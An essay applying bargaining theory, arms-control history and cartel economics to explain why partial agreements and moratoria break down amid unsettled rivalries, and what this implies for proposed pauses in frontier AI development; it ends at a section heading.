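# Why Partial Arms-Control Agreements and Moratoria Break Down When the Underlying Rivalry Is Unsettled, and What This Means for AI Pauses

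## What a partial agreement is, and what counts as its failure

In a partial agreement, rivals who cannot settle a quarrel agree to stop or cap one activity, such as building battleships, catching fish or training larger AI models. Many twentieth-century arms treaties were partial agreements, and in 2026 AI companies and governments began to discuss whether AI needs something similar.

Imagine that two fleets from opposite sides of a bay fish the same cod bank, and each claims it as its own. Cod have become scarce, so the skippers agree to keep every boat in port from March through May, while the fish spawn. They do not decide who owns the bank, because they have tried before and failed.

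The underlying dispute is the unsettled question of who gets access, market share, territory or strategic advantage. For the crews, it is who owns the fishing bank. A moratorium, or pause, is a temporary stop to a named activity, such as the crews' stay in port. A truce suspends hostile measures, in war or in trade, without settling the quarrel. If the crews had been cutting each other's nets and promised to stop, but both kept fishing, they would have a truce without a moratorium.

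One side can declare a moratorium without an agreement. A fleet could announce that its boats will stay in port and hope that the other fleet follows, but the other fleet would have promised nothing. According to a Fudan University account of one proposed AI pause, a laboratory that stops alone falls behind its competitors technically and commercially. The proposal therefore made the pause conditional on leading laboratories in several countries stopping together, with effective verification.

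Almost any agreement between rivals leaves something open, so "partial" here means that the agreement leaves open the question that drove the activity it limits. A disagreement about harbour lights would not affect the fleets' closed season. But the fleets overfish partly because each fears that the other will establish its claim to the bank by fishing there, and three months in port do nothing to reduce that fear.

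### What the agreement leaves open

Access is the ability or permission to use a resource, technology or territory. For the fleets, the question is who may fish the bank, and a boundary that both accepted would settle it.

Market share is each side's portion of the trade. The fleets could draw their line and still compete for the same buyers. A closed season can even intensify this competition, since a buyer who finds no cod in April may switch permanently to a third port.

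Strategic advantage is a position from which one side can get its way in later disputes, including disputes unrelated to fishing. A fleet with faster boats and a harbour at the mouth of the bay could keep the other fleet off the bank regardless of what the two had signed. Strategic advantage is harder to share than a fishing ground or a market because two rivals cannot both be ahead of each other, though they can sometimes trade one advantage for another. *The Purposes of Arms Control*, a review of why states limit weapons, gives the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as an example. The treaty gave the United States a ten-to-six lead over Japan in battleship tonnage. In return, the United States agreed not to fortify its bases in the Western Pacific, which left Japan with a substantial advantage in Northeast Asia.

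The rivalry over AI involves all of these. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026, describes a commercial rivalry between companies and a national one, in which countries have a growing stake in the most capable systems. The dispute over access is mainly about advanced computer chips. Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) restates a plan in which the United States would seek coordination with China on AI safety while "holding the line on export controls". An agreement on these terms would be partial by design, since it would leave the dispute over chips unresolved.

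### Four ways of ending

The fleets' agreement may expire without renewal. The boats go out on the first of June, as planned, and nobody proposes another closed season the next spring.

One side may also withdraw openly. In April one fleet tells the other that it has debts to pay and that its boats will sail on Monday. Many treaties allow withdrawal. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited US and Soviet defences against each other's missiles, but either party could leave if its "supreme interests" were at stake. Soviet negotiators thought the exit clause unnecessary, according to *The Purposes of Arms Control*, but officials in the US Defense Department and on the National Security Council staff insisted on it because they hoped to build the defences later.

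A secret breach is harder to detect, as when a few boats slip out at night without lights and the other fleet learns of it in May or never. A breakout is a sudden or secret return to the limited activity in order to gain a lead. The response window is the time the complying party has to detect the breakout and answer it before the lead becomes decisive. Germany and Japan both cheated on their arms-control commitments between the world wars. The other naval powers also sought advantage, but within the limits they had signed.

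Parties can seek advantage within the rules to such an extent that the agreement remains in force only formally while they compete elsewhere. For example, two fishing fleets that have agreed to keep every boat in port until June might order bigger boats and set nets from the beach in the meantime. This is displacement, the movement of competition from the limited activity to one that the agreement does not cover. The ABM Treaty barred both sides from testing or deploying exotic new kinds of missile defence but allowed research short of testing. Some strategists welcome displacement. They want an arms agreement to shift the contest from the number of weapons to their quality if their own side is stronger there.

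Real cases do not always fit one of these endings. A secret breach often turns into an open withdrawal once the other side finds out, which gives the agreement two possible end dates, perhaps years apart. Displacement may leave no end date, so a historian who counts only formal terminations would record the closed season as a success even if the beach nets had taken all the cod.

### Lasting and being useful

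An agreement that expires on schedule has not necessarily failed. The skippers wanted a closed season so that the cod could spawn, and by June the cod have spawned. It would be stronger evidence of failure if the fleets had wanted a second closed season and could not agree on one, or if they had come out of the first on worse terms than they went in. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) observes that most proposals to limit AI development also envision an end to the limits, because broad restrictions forgo the benefits of AI for as long as they last.

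An agreement's durability is how long it holds. Its usefulness is how much better things go than they would have gone without it. If the fleets closed the bank every year in a month when storms keep the boats in port anyway, their agreement might last for decades and save no fish. Closing it for six weeks at the height of spawning might save the stock, even if the agreement then collapsed.

Usefulness also depends on what each party wanted. *The Purposes of Arms Control* describes two camps of American officials behind the ABM Treaty. One camp wanted stability and believed that missile defences were inherently dangerous, so limits on them should be permanent. The other wanted military advantage and tended to see arms agreements as "temporary tools whose utility may expire". For these officials, the treaty held off Soviet deployments until Congress was ready to pay for American ones. When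 the United States gave notice of withdrawal in 2001, after almost thirty years, the stability camp had reason to call it a loss, and the advantage camp had reason to say the treaty had served its purpose. How long the treaty lasted does not show which camp was right.

How much a moratorium achieves also depends on what the parties do with the time. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that the pause some people proposed in 2023 made little sense because the models of that year were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of strong ones. He thinks an extra year or two now would be very valuable if developers spent it on alignment, the work of making AI systems behave in keeping with human intentions. This is an untested forecast by the head of a company with a large stake in the matter, but the question of how the time will be used applies to any pause.

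### Why such agreements might fail

One explanation is that partial agreements fail because the underlying dispute is still open. Neither fleet has given up its claim to the bank, so each spends the spring preparing for June. Nor can either credibly promise to keep the bargain once its position improves, which political scientists call a commitment problem. Some critics of disarmament have long made a related argument, that states arm because of existing political differences and would have to resolve them before they could disarm. If this explanation is right, partial agreements should fail sooner where the dispute is sharper, even where inspection is good.

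These agreements may instead fail for reasons that have little to do with the dispute. Perhaps neither harbour has a watchman, so nobody can tell how many boats are out. Perhaps someone invents a net that takes a season's catch in a week, so three months in port no longer protect the stock. Two fleets with no quarrel over ownership could have the same problems. In practice the causes are hard to separate, because many failed agreements had both an open dispute that gave the parties a motive to cheat and poor inspection that let them do it.

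Partial agreements may also last about as well as other agreements between enemies, in which case there is nothing special to explain. A fair comparison is difficult because of a selection effect: rivals sign agreements mostly where agreement is easy or where they need it most, so raw survival rates mislead. Fishing fleets that agree to stay in port only in bad weather will have an excellent record, while those that agree only when the cod are nearly gone and the crews have come to blows will have a poor one. Either record would show little about the effect of leaving ownership of the fishing ground unsettled.

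Rival powers can reach hard agreements, such as the limits on nuclear arms, ozone-depleting chemicals and greenhouse gases that Gan (2026) cites in *Agreements Have a Clock*. That doesn't settle how long an agreement on AI could hold. In one worked example from Gan's mathematical model, a pause is supportable only for a limited time.

### What "pausing" AI can mean

The fleets' closed season stops a single activity, but AI development has several stages, and a developer can stop one while continuing the others. Developers first collect and clean a very large body of data, much of it from the internet. In pre-training, the model learns from this data and acquires its basic abilities. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) describes pre-training as the most expensive and time-consuming stage. It needs a great deal of compute, the computing capacity used to train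 and run AI models, so policies on access to computing affect it strongly, as *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out. Post-training then shapes the model's skills and behaviour, for instance by using examples that people have labelled or rewarding successful attempts at a task. The developer tests the model, uses it in-house or releases it to customers, and keeps monitoring and updating it. Running a finished model, called inference, also takes compute. The stages often overlap. A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability reached so far.

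A "pause" might therefore stop only the largest pre-training runs, or all training, or some kinds of research, or the release of new models, or even the running of old ones. The pause Anthropic announced on 30 November 2026 is narrow: the company delayed pre-training its next frontier model from November to January, but its current models stay available (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*) and its smaller-scale research continues. Anthropic has also adopted a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to improve later ones (Gangwar, 2026, *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*). This wait pauses the use of a model, and training can continue during it.

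Amodei calls a pause in AI development "infeasible and undesirable" and asks for "pacing", which would slow progress without halting it. The equivalent for fishing fleets would be a cap on days at sea instead of a closed season.

Drafts of international agreements have to specify which stage of AI development they limit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) limits training and post-training separately. It would prohibit post-training above 10²³ FLOP on models that already existed when the agreement took effect. (FLOP are floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps used to measure compute.) Many of those models are already in public hands. According to the draft's notes, governments cannot stop people from using them but could prevent large modifications. Monitoring would begin at 10²² FLOP, which 16 Nvidia H100 chips would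 take about a week to reach, so hobbyists would be unlikely to cross that threshold by accident.

*The Closing Window* (2026) sets out a regime that also starts from a ceiling on training compute. States would also restrict research that weakens the ceiling, such as work on training a model across scattered computers, and they would monitor inference if catastrophically dangerous systems already existed. They would add these measures because of displacement. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* explains that a cap on compute does not by itself pause AI development, since better data and algorithms continue to improve the models.

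### Why the question is live in late 2026

In September 2026 Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI all said that AI development needs to slow down. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) lists obstacles to coordination, including competition at home and abroad, the profit motive and resistance from President Trump. Later that month six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) also reports the launch of Team Human, a public campaign for an international agreement to slow AI down. At a meeting on 3 December the signatories agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with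 signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The White House has also taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

None of this has ended the competition. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September and has since cited the competitive disadvantage of doing so as a reason for common standards (Anews, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, 2026). Amodei estimates that a few months at most usually separate one American developer from the next, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to twelve months (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). If a six-week delay set a company back the full six weeks, it would use up between a tenth and a quarter of that lead over China.

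## Bargaining theory: how an open dispute weakens a limited agreement

Nuclear strategists have argued since the early Cold War about whether countries can usefully limit their weapons while they remain enemies. One school holds that enemies are the ones who need arms control. Its opponents reply that enemies can achieve it only when they have little need for it. Bargaining theory, the mathematical study of how parties divide gains and keep promises, helps show where each view is right.

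### Arms control between enemies

In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin find "strong elements of mutual interest" in the military relations of potential enemies (quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control*, 2009). Neither side wants a war, both would like the arms competition to be cheaper and less risky, and both would gain from limiting the violence if war came.

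*Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization* (Schelling, 1960) uses protection against surprise attack as its main example. If each side's missiles could survive a first strike, neither side would gain by striking first or have to fire in a hurry for fear of losing its force. Each government could therefore improve its own defences by cooperating with the other, even if they scrapped no weapons and still disagreed about everything else.

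The strategist Colin Gray rejected this view in *House of Cards* (1992), concluding that arms control has never worked because it cannot. He used the term Arms Control Paradox for the idea that the more strongly nations are moved to fight each other, the less interest they have in limiting the means of doing so. He also used to say that arms control works best when it is needed least. For example, the United States could easily sign an arms treaty with Britain or France but doesn't need one.

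*Why Arms Control Must Fail* (Trachtenberg, 2025) applies the argument to the present. Trachtenberg, a former US deputy under secretary of defense, believes that Russia and China are building up their militaries to displace the United States as the leading power, and that they will not accept meaningful limits because that would mean giving up this goal. His main historical example is the ABM Treaty. American officials expected limits on missile defence to remove the Soviet Union's reason for building large offensive forces, but the greatest Soviet build-up of weapons able to destroy American forces came after the treaty.

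In his foreword to *Enduring Arms Control Myths* (Dodge 2026), Keith Payne argues that hostility frustrates arms control. When hostility eases, the drive for arms weakens, and negotiators can then make progress. On this account, a treaty results from better relations and does nothing to bring them about.

Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, reply that arms control has never depended on trust, and that a government needs only to judge that the other side also expects to benefit. They point out that rivals have signed agreements both when relations were good and when they were tense. The United States and the Soviet Union concluded SALT I, their first agreement to limit strategic arms, during the détente of 1972. They signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned a class of ground-launched missiles, in 1987, when relations were, in Egel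 and Vaynman's view, tense.

The 1987 example is weaker than it looks. Egel and Vaynman also report that Soviet leaders became less anxious about military secrecy in the mid-1980s, and Gray's followers could argue that this thaw made the treaty possible. They would find it harder to explain why the two governments negotiated it while the Soviet Union was violating the ABM Treaty with a radar at Krasnoyarsk. Washington knew about the violation and still thought a new agreement was worth having.

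Even so, mutual benefit is only a partial answer to Gray's objection, because two rivals can both prefer a deal to no deal and still fail to reach or keep one.

### Why a long future helps and hurts

Many political scientists explain cooperation between rivals with the repeated Prisoners' Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither cheats than if both cheat. Players who meet only once will cheat. If they meet repeatedly, the threat of retaliation can deter cheating, provided they care enough about later rounds. Political scientists usually call this concern the "shadow of the future" and conclude that a longer shadow makes cooperation more likely.

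Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, objected that states must first decide which deal to enforce. A treaty can nearly always be written in many ways, and the parties rank them differently. His model therefore has two stages. In the first, each of two states holds out for whichever of two possible deals it prefers, and both lose something until they agree. When one gives in, the deal takes effect, and from then on each state can comply or cheat. A state that cheats benefits until the other can detect the violation and respond, a period Fearon calls the detection lag. If either state sees the other cheat, both cheat from then on.

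A state will comply under these rules if

rΔ ≤ ln[(a + c) / (a − z)]

Here r is the rate at which the state discounts the future, Δ is the detection lag, a is what it gains per unit of time while cheating undetected, c is what it loses per unit of time when there is no cooperation, and z is what it gets from the deal when both comply. The condition must hold for both states, each with its own c and z. Compliance is easier when states are patient, when cheating is detected quickly and when they would lose more without cooperation. Lopsided deals are harder to keep because the state with the smaller share has less to lose. Suppose a is 2, c is 1 and the discount rate is 10 percent a year. A state with half the benefit will comply if the detection lag is under about 6.9 years. For a state with only a fifth of the benefit, the limit falls to about 5.1 years.

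While the states are still bargaining, though, patience delays agreement. Whoever wins the better terms will enjoy them for as long as the deal lasts, so a patient state has more reason to hold out for them. It also loses less by waiting, since it values next year's benefits almost as much as this year's. In one of Fearon's numerical examples, the better deal's gain over no agreement is a fifth larger than the worse deal's. If leaders discount the future by 10 percent a year, then in the slowest equilibrium of the game they agree within a year about 63 percent of the time, and the average wait is one year. At a discount rate of 2 percent, the same formula gives an average wait of five years.

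This result depends on there being only two deals to choose from. When bargainers can propose any split and know each other's costs, standard models predict that they settle at once. When they are unsure of each other's costs, the models' predictions differ, but in some, patient bargainers still delay because a strong party shows its strength by holding out. So a long future can make agreement harder, but does not necessarily do so.

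Fearon also finds that states settle sooner when the gains from cooperation will be short-lived, because they have less to gain by holding out for better terms. For example, central banks quickly agree to support a currency together, while Russia and Japan have disputed the Kurile Islands for decades. This helps explain the appeal of a moratorium that postpones the main dispute, since rivals give up little by agreeing to stop one activity for six months.

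The short horizon that makes such a deal easy to sign also makes it easy to break, because the parties have little future cooperation to lose. In the strictest version of the theory, a known final date rules out cooperation from the start. No party has a reason to comply in the last period, so none has a reason to comply in the period before it, and so on back to the first. Fearon gives this argument little weight because small changes in the assumptions, such as doubt about the exact end date, can restore cooperation. A moratorium that the parties may renew creates that doubt. But if they expect to renew it many times, its terms will matter for years, so they have a reason to bargain hard over them after all.

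Postponement may also prolong the underlying dispute. In Fearon's formula, states settle sooner when going without a settlement harms them more, and a partial agreement is meant to reduce that harm. In the example with an average wait of one year, a partial agreement that cuts the harm to each side from 5 to 1 raises the average wait to five years. Fearon does not apply his formula to partial agreements, and the comparison assumes that the parties would otherwise have bargained seriously, but it is a reason to doubt that a partial agreement helps diplomats settle the rest by giving them more time.

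The early Cold War is Fearon's main case. Both superpowers expected to deal with each other for a long time. The usual theory predicts cooperation in that situation, but they built up arms instead. Poor inspection was part of the reason. But John Foster Dulles, the US secretary of state, wrote in June 1955 that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely. He thought the bargaining power this gave the United States should not be "cheaply relinquished". On Fearon's reading, Dulles accepted the costs of an arms race because he expected better terms later.

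Matthew Evangelista, who studied the same negotiations, concluded that most American officials preferred an unlimited race to any agreement they could get. If he is right, there was no mutual interest and Fearon's model does not apply. Evangelista accepts that Dulles and Eisenhower thought the race costly, but he argues that the Joint Chiefs of Staff disagreed and had the power to block concessions. One memo is not enough to establish whose preferences decided the policy. Fearon also does not test his theory systematically, because that would require measuring how heavily leaders discount the future.

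His model does explain some of the appeal of Gray's aphorism. States have no reason to negotiate seriously over promises they could not enforce. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, whose work Fearon discusses, add that states promise only as much as they expect they can enforce. Good compliance may therefore mean only that the parties promised little. This selection effect would produce many treaties that worked but were barely needed, even if arms control could sometimes do more.

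### How the dispute raises the temptation to cheat

We can put numbers on the danger using the two fishing fleets that close their bank every spring. If both stay in port, each gains 3 from the healthier stock. A fleet that fishes while the other stays in port gains 5. If both fish, the equivalent of an arms race, each gains 1. Assume that if either fleet cheats, both fish every spring afterward.

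Compared with the race, a fleet that complies gains 2 every spring for as long as the agreement lasts, while a fleet that cheats gains 4 only once. A fleet therefore complies if the weight it puts on next spring, relative to this one, is at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 0.5, and cheats if the weight is lower.

Suppose the weight is 0.8, so the fleets are patient enough, but they still have not settled who owns the bank. Let q be the chance each year that this quarrel ends the closed season for good even though nobody has cheated, perhaps because two boats collide in August and the crews stop speaking. Next spring's cooperation is now uncertain, so its effective weight falls to 0.8(1 − q). The agreement holds while this is at least 0.5, so q can be as high as 37.5 percent. At that level of risk, the closed season would last less than three years on average, though the fleets would comply until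 it ended.

The ownership dispute can also increase the gain from cheating, because a fleet that fishes the bank alone may strengthen its claim to it. If cheating brings both a catch of cod and a head start in the dispute, it might be worth 9 instead of 5. The necessary weight then rises to (9 − 3)/(9 − 1), or 0.75, and q can be no higher than 6.25 percent. The fleets would have to expect their agreement to last at least sixteen years, on average, before the dispute disrupted it.

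| Payoff from cheating on a complier | Weight on the next period needed for compliance | Highest yearly risk of breakdown, if the actual weight is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.50 | 37.5% |
| 7 | 0.67 | 16.7% |
| 9 | 0.75 | 6.25% |
| 11 | 0.80 | 0% |

The payoffs are invented, so only the direction of the effect applies outside the example, not the percentages. An open dispute shortens the future the parties expect to share, which alone does only moderate damage. The damage is far greater if the activity the agreement limits is also a way to win the dispute. At a yearly risk of 10 percent, compliance is worth about 7.1 more than the race. Cheating is worth 4 more if it brings only fish, and 8 more if it also helps to win the bank.

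Real governments seldom retaliate as harshly as the fleets. The Krasnoyarsk radar did not end the ABM Treaty, and Egel and Vaynman describe agreements that handle violations through joint commissions, or through sanctions that the other parties lift when the violator returns to compliance. Milder responses help an agreement survive accidents and misunderstandings, but they also reduce the penalty for cheating. The example also assumes that the victim notices the cheating within one season. Slow inspection would give the cheater a longer lead, though quick inspection has its own drawbacks.

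Each side also has to remain able to retaliate. Fearon points out that the threat of retaliation may fail to protect an agreement when current dealings change who will be stronger later. For example, a fleet that has lost the fishing bank cannot punish the winner by fishing there.

### When one side is catching up

Power can also shift without cheating, which creates the commitment problem that *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) describes. A side that is weak now but growing stronger would like to buy off its rival with a promise of future benefits. Once it is strong, it will be able to get better terms and will want to break the promise, and this is certain if the shift is large and fast enough. The rival can foresee this, so it uses its strength while it still has it.

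Suppose the fishing bank is worth 100 and a fight over it would cost each fleet 10. The northern fleet is larger today and would win 70 by fighting, or 60 after costs. The southern fleet has new boats on order. Once they arrive, it could win 60 by fighting, or 50 after costs, so it will refuse any settlement that gives it less than 50. The northern fleet can therefore get 60 by fighting now, but at most 50 by waiting. The southern fleet would promise it 65 to keep the peace, because a fight today would leave the southern fleet with only 20. But the southern fleet will have no reason to keep that promise once its boats arrive, and the northern fleet knows this. The northern fleet therefore fights now, and the two fleets lose 20 between them.

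An advance transfer might prevent the fight. If the southern fleet handed over at least 10 before its boats arrived, and the northern fleet could count on 50 later, the northern fleet would lose nothing by waiting. This stops working when the shift is so large that the rising side cannot hand over enough in advance.

Breakout from a moratorium creates much the same problem. According to Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), Powell shows that an advantage from striking first has the same effect as a large, rapid shift in power. Each side must either strike or give the other the chance to strike first. Under a moratorium, each side may fear that the other will resume first. If resuming first would give a decisive lead, both have a reason to resume even though both would rather keep the moratorium.

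A freeze can weaken or strengthen the leader's incentive to use its advantage now. If it stops both sides where they stand, the incentive weakens because the follower is no longer catching up. But if the follower can keep improving in ways the freeze does not cover, the leader loses ground every month it complies. The effect on the leader's incentive depends on how fast the gap closes during the pause compared with how fast it would have closed anyway.

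Either side may break a truce, so Powell's mechanism identifies a danger but is a poor guide to which side will act on it. Monteiro and Debs (2018) explain in *An Economic Theory of War* that in standard models the declining state breaks the peace, because a rising state wants peace to last so that it can go on growing. But they note that Germany and Japan were weak, rising states when they went to war in the Second World War.

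Fearon (1995) distinguished the commitment problem from misjudgement, the main rival explanation for failed bargains. States can misjudge each other because each knows things about its own strength and resolve that others do not, and has reasons to bluff. Powell thinks this explanation often accounts poorly for long conflicts. Hotlines and data exchanges can correct a misjudgement, but they cannot make a promise credible if both sides already understand that one of them will later want to break it.

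### When postponing the dispute helps

Rivals don't always need to settle their main quarrel first. If new fishing grounds open elsewhere, owning the old bank matters less, so a head start is worth less, the payoff from cheating falls from 9 towards 5, and the closed season can survive a much worse quarrel. The fleets also have less reason to hold out over ownership, because Fearon's bargainers settle sooner when the better and worse deals are close in value. Postponing a settlement does harm when the prize is gaining value, because each year of delay makes a head start more tempting.

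Fleets that do not trust each other at the outset can still comply if they have good reason to think that a season of compliance will improve relations. Suppose cheating again yields 9, but the fleets expect that if they get through the first year, the quarrel will never threaten the closed season again. They will then comply in the first spring even if the risk of breakdown that year is as high as 25 percent, four times what they could tolerate if the risk were permanent.

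The two schools disagree especially sharply about whether arms agreements improve relations. The American Academy of Arts & Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control and the Impact of the Russia-Ukraine War* argues, in direct reply to Gray's paradox, that pursuing restraint can help create better relations, and that better relations make restraint easier. Dodge denies that the arms control process ever had such power over US-Soviet relations. Treaties and thaws often came close together during the Cold War, so their timing alone cannot show which caused which. There is clearer support for the more modest claim that an agreement signed while relations are good may remain useful when they are bad. Egel and Vaynman note that European agreements from the end of the Cold War, such as the Vienna Document on military transparency, continued to reduce risks after relations with Russia had soured.

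Sometimes the parties can set aside the part of a problem that they cannot yet solve. By July 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union had been negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests for six years, but they still disagreed on how many inspections the Soviets would allow and how inspectors would work. They gave up on the complete ban and signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which left underground testing legal. Each side could easily tell whether the other had resumed tests in the atmosphere, and could resume its own in reply. President Kennedy regarded the treaty as less than he wanted but better than nothing. The treaty fits the theory well, because a sudden return to atmospheric testing would have given neither side much of a lead before the other responded.

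### Linking the dispute to the deal

Governments that fear an open dispute can make the arms agreement depend on progress in the dispute, which diplomats call linkage, or keep the two separate. Trachtenberg quotes the analysts Lawrence Korb and Stephen Cimbala, who favor separation. They argue that the war in Ukraine should not delay US-Russian talks on replacing New START, the treaty that limited the two countries' strategic nuclear weapons until it expired. Dodge considers separation one of the main American mistakes of the Cold War. It made it easier to tell the public that negotiations served US interests regardless of Soviet aims, which she thinks should have decided the matter.

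Negotiating a limited agreement separately from the underlying dispute gets an agreement sooner, because the parties have less to divide, but the risk of breakdown remains. If they negotiate both together, everything in dispute is at stake, so they will probably hold out longer. If they do settle, the dispute can no longer break the agreement, and a head start no longer helps either side win the dispute.

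In the fleet example, whether to accept a closed season now or wait for a full settlement depends on the temptation to cheat. Suppose the dispute over the bank has a 25 percent chance each year of ending the closed season. If cheating yields 5, a closed season without a settlement is worth 5 more to each fleet than the race. A closed season with ownership settled would be worth 10 more, counted from the year it begins. If each year counts for 0.8 of the year before, a full settlement is just worth three more years of racing, but not four. If cheating yields 9, a closed season without a settlement would not hold, so the fleets lose nothing by waiting for a settlement, however long it takes. The comparison assumes that the fleets cannot close the bank now and keep negotiating over ownership. Doing both would be better than either course if the closed season held and the talks did not stall.

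Gray's school is therefore most convincing when the weapons are themselves the means of winning the dispute, as Trachtenberg believes the Chinese and Russian build-ups are. Schelling and Halperin's case is strongest for activities that are dangerous or expensive for both sides and do little to decide who wins. Many activities are somewhere in between, and rivals may disagree about where a given activity falls.

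Linkage can also mean trading across several issues without demanding that the rival settle the quarrel first. Fearon discusses Robert Keohane's argument that standing international institutions make such trades easier because they group issues together, so a state that loses on one can receive a side payment on another. The Washington Naval Treaty's exchange of battleships for bases was one such trade. Such a trade can also address the fear that the other side will gain more and use its gains later. Fearon points out that this fear should block a deal only if the parties cannot divide the benefits so as to preserve the existing balance of power. But a package has more parts that can fail. If disputes over two issues each have an independent 10 percent chance per year of ending the whole agreement, the combined risk is 19 percent per year.

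Amodei's plan for coordination with China on AI would separate the issues, leaving the dispute over chips open. The theory suggests that the plan's prospects depend more on how much a country could gain in the wider rivalry by secretly resuming what the agreement had stopped than on how bitter the chip dispute becomes.

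## Displacement and inspection: two more reasons for failure

An agreement can fail even if nobody breaks it. Skippers who promised to stay in port until June may do so but compete in other ways all spring. Or they may never agree on anything useful, because neither side will let the other's men into its harbour to count the boats. Economists who study cartels have explained how competition shifts to other areas, and political scientists have explained why rivals keep inspectors out.

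### Agreeing on price and competing on capacity

Firms sometimes agree on one matter, such as price, while they compete on others, such as capacity, advertising or research. Economists call this semicollusion. *Semicollusion* (Steen and Sørgard, 2009) describes the German coal cartel of the 1920s, whose members agreed on total output and divided it in proportion to each firm's capacity. Every firm built more capacity to get a bigger share, and eventually the industry could produce about 25 percent more than its peak output during the boom.

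Fershtman and Gandal (1994), in *Disadvantageous semicollusion*, showed that such firms can earn less than if they had never agreed on price. In their model, two firms first build capacity at a cost of γ per unit, where γ is less than 1/4, and then make and sell identical goods at no further cost. At a price of p, customers buy 1 − p units.

If the firms compete throughout, each builds (1 − γ)/3, uses all of it and earns a profit of (1 − γ)²/9. If they collude on price, they charge 1/2, sell 1/2 and share revenue of 1/4. They split the sales in proportion to capacity, so each builds extra capacity to win a larger share. Each builds 1/(16γ), at a cost of 1/16, and keeps a profit of 1/16.

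Suppose γ is 0.1. Competing firms each build capacity of 0.3, charge 0.4 and earn 0.09. Colluding firms each build capacity of 0.625, charge 0.5 and earn 0.0625. The colluding firms charge a quarter more, earn 31 percent less and leave 60 percent of their capacity idle. Both would gain by committing in advance not to collude on price, but neither can credibly promise this, because colluding is profitable once the plants exist.

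The same thing can happen with research. In a second version of the model, firms that collude on output spend more on research to cut their costs, and they lose overall if research is cheap enough. But Steen and Sørgard cite several real cartels that raised their members' profits.

Norwegian cement is the best-measured case. *On the Workings of a Cartel* (Röller and Steen, 2005) draws on unusually good data because the cartel was legal. From 1923 the producers sold through a joint office, which gave each firm a share of the home market in proportion to its capacity. After the Second World War, the government rationed imports of the equipment they needed to expand. It had lifted these controls by the mid-1950s, and the firms began to add capacity. Between 1955 and 1968, production rose by 150 percent and Norwegian consumption by only 50 percent. By 1968 the firms were exporting 828,000 tonnes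 a year, almost as much as the industry's entire output in 1955, at prices that did not cover the cost of the added capacity.

Firms might have expanded anyway once rationing ended, so the timing alone doesn't prove the explanation. Steen and Sørgard tested it more directly in an earlier study. If the firms had also agreed on capacity, growth in the home market should have reduced exports, because they would have sold more of their cement at home. But in the cartel's last years, exports rose with the home market, as semicollusion predicts.

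The three producers ended the race in 1968 by merging, and the merged company closed the surplus capacity during the 1970s. The merger settled the dispute over market share that the price agreement had left open for 45 years, but rival states can rarely merge.

A cartel can also extend its agreement to the activity where the members still compete. Steen and Sørgard report a study of twelve Japanese industries with export cartels, all of which set minimum prices. Only four performed well, and three of those four also limited capacity. The sample is small, but it suggests that a wider agreement can contain displacement if its members can enforce it.

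### A contest in which a ban saves nothing

States have no joint sales office to reward the side that builds more, but greater strength often brings a larger share of whatever they are disputing. Suppose that two fleets compete for a fishing bank worth 100, and each wins it with a probability equal to its share of their total spending. If the northern fleet spends x and the southern fleet spends y, the northern fleet's expected gain is

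100x/(x + y) − x

Another unit of spending raises its expected winnings by 100y/(x + y)², so it keeps spending until this equals 1, the cost of the unit. The southern fleet makes the same calculation. Since the fleets are alike, x equals y, the condition becomes 100/(4x) = 1, and each spends 25. Each has an even chance of winning 100, so its expected net gain is 25. Together the fleets spend 50, which is half the value of the bank.

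Now suppose the fleets ban their large boats and switch to beach nets, which are half as effective for the same money. Spending x now buys x/2 of effective effort, so the northern fleet wins with probability (x/2)/(x/2 + y/2). The halves cancel, leaving x/(x + y) as before, so each fleet still spends 25. They would spend the same amount if the nets were a tenth as effective, because only relative effort affects the odds of winning.

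Settling part of the dispute would save money. If the fleets agreed on who owned half the bank, they would have only 50 left to fight over, and each would spend 12.5.

A ban on a tool can also save money if the substitute differs in other ways:

| After the ban | Each fleet spends | Northern fleet's net gain | Southern fleet's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally available substitute, half as effective | 25 | 25 | 25 |
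| No substitute; the fleets share the bank | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Substitute works twice as well for the northern fleet | 22.2 | 44.4 | 11.1 |
| Substitute can win only 40 of the 100; the fleets share the rest | 10 | 40 | 40 |
| Extra spending on the substitute has less effect on who wins | 12.5 | 37.5 | 37.5 |

In the last row, a fleet that spends twice as much as its rival wins 59 percent of the time instead of 67 percent, so outspending the rival is less worthwhile. Unequal access reduces spending a little, but it leaves the southern fleet worse off than before the ban, so that fleet would refuse the ban or break it.

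The bans that save the most also create the greatest temptation to cheat. When both fleets have switched to beach nets, a fleet that secretly spends its 25 on large boats wins two-thirds of the time and gains 41.7 on average instead of 25. When there is no substitute and the other fleet spends nothing, a fleet that secretly spends 1 always wins and gains 99 instead of 50. Real contests are less extreme, but a ban that ends the competition will generally need closer inspection than one that only moves it to a substitute.

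### Why rivals keep inspectors out

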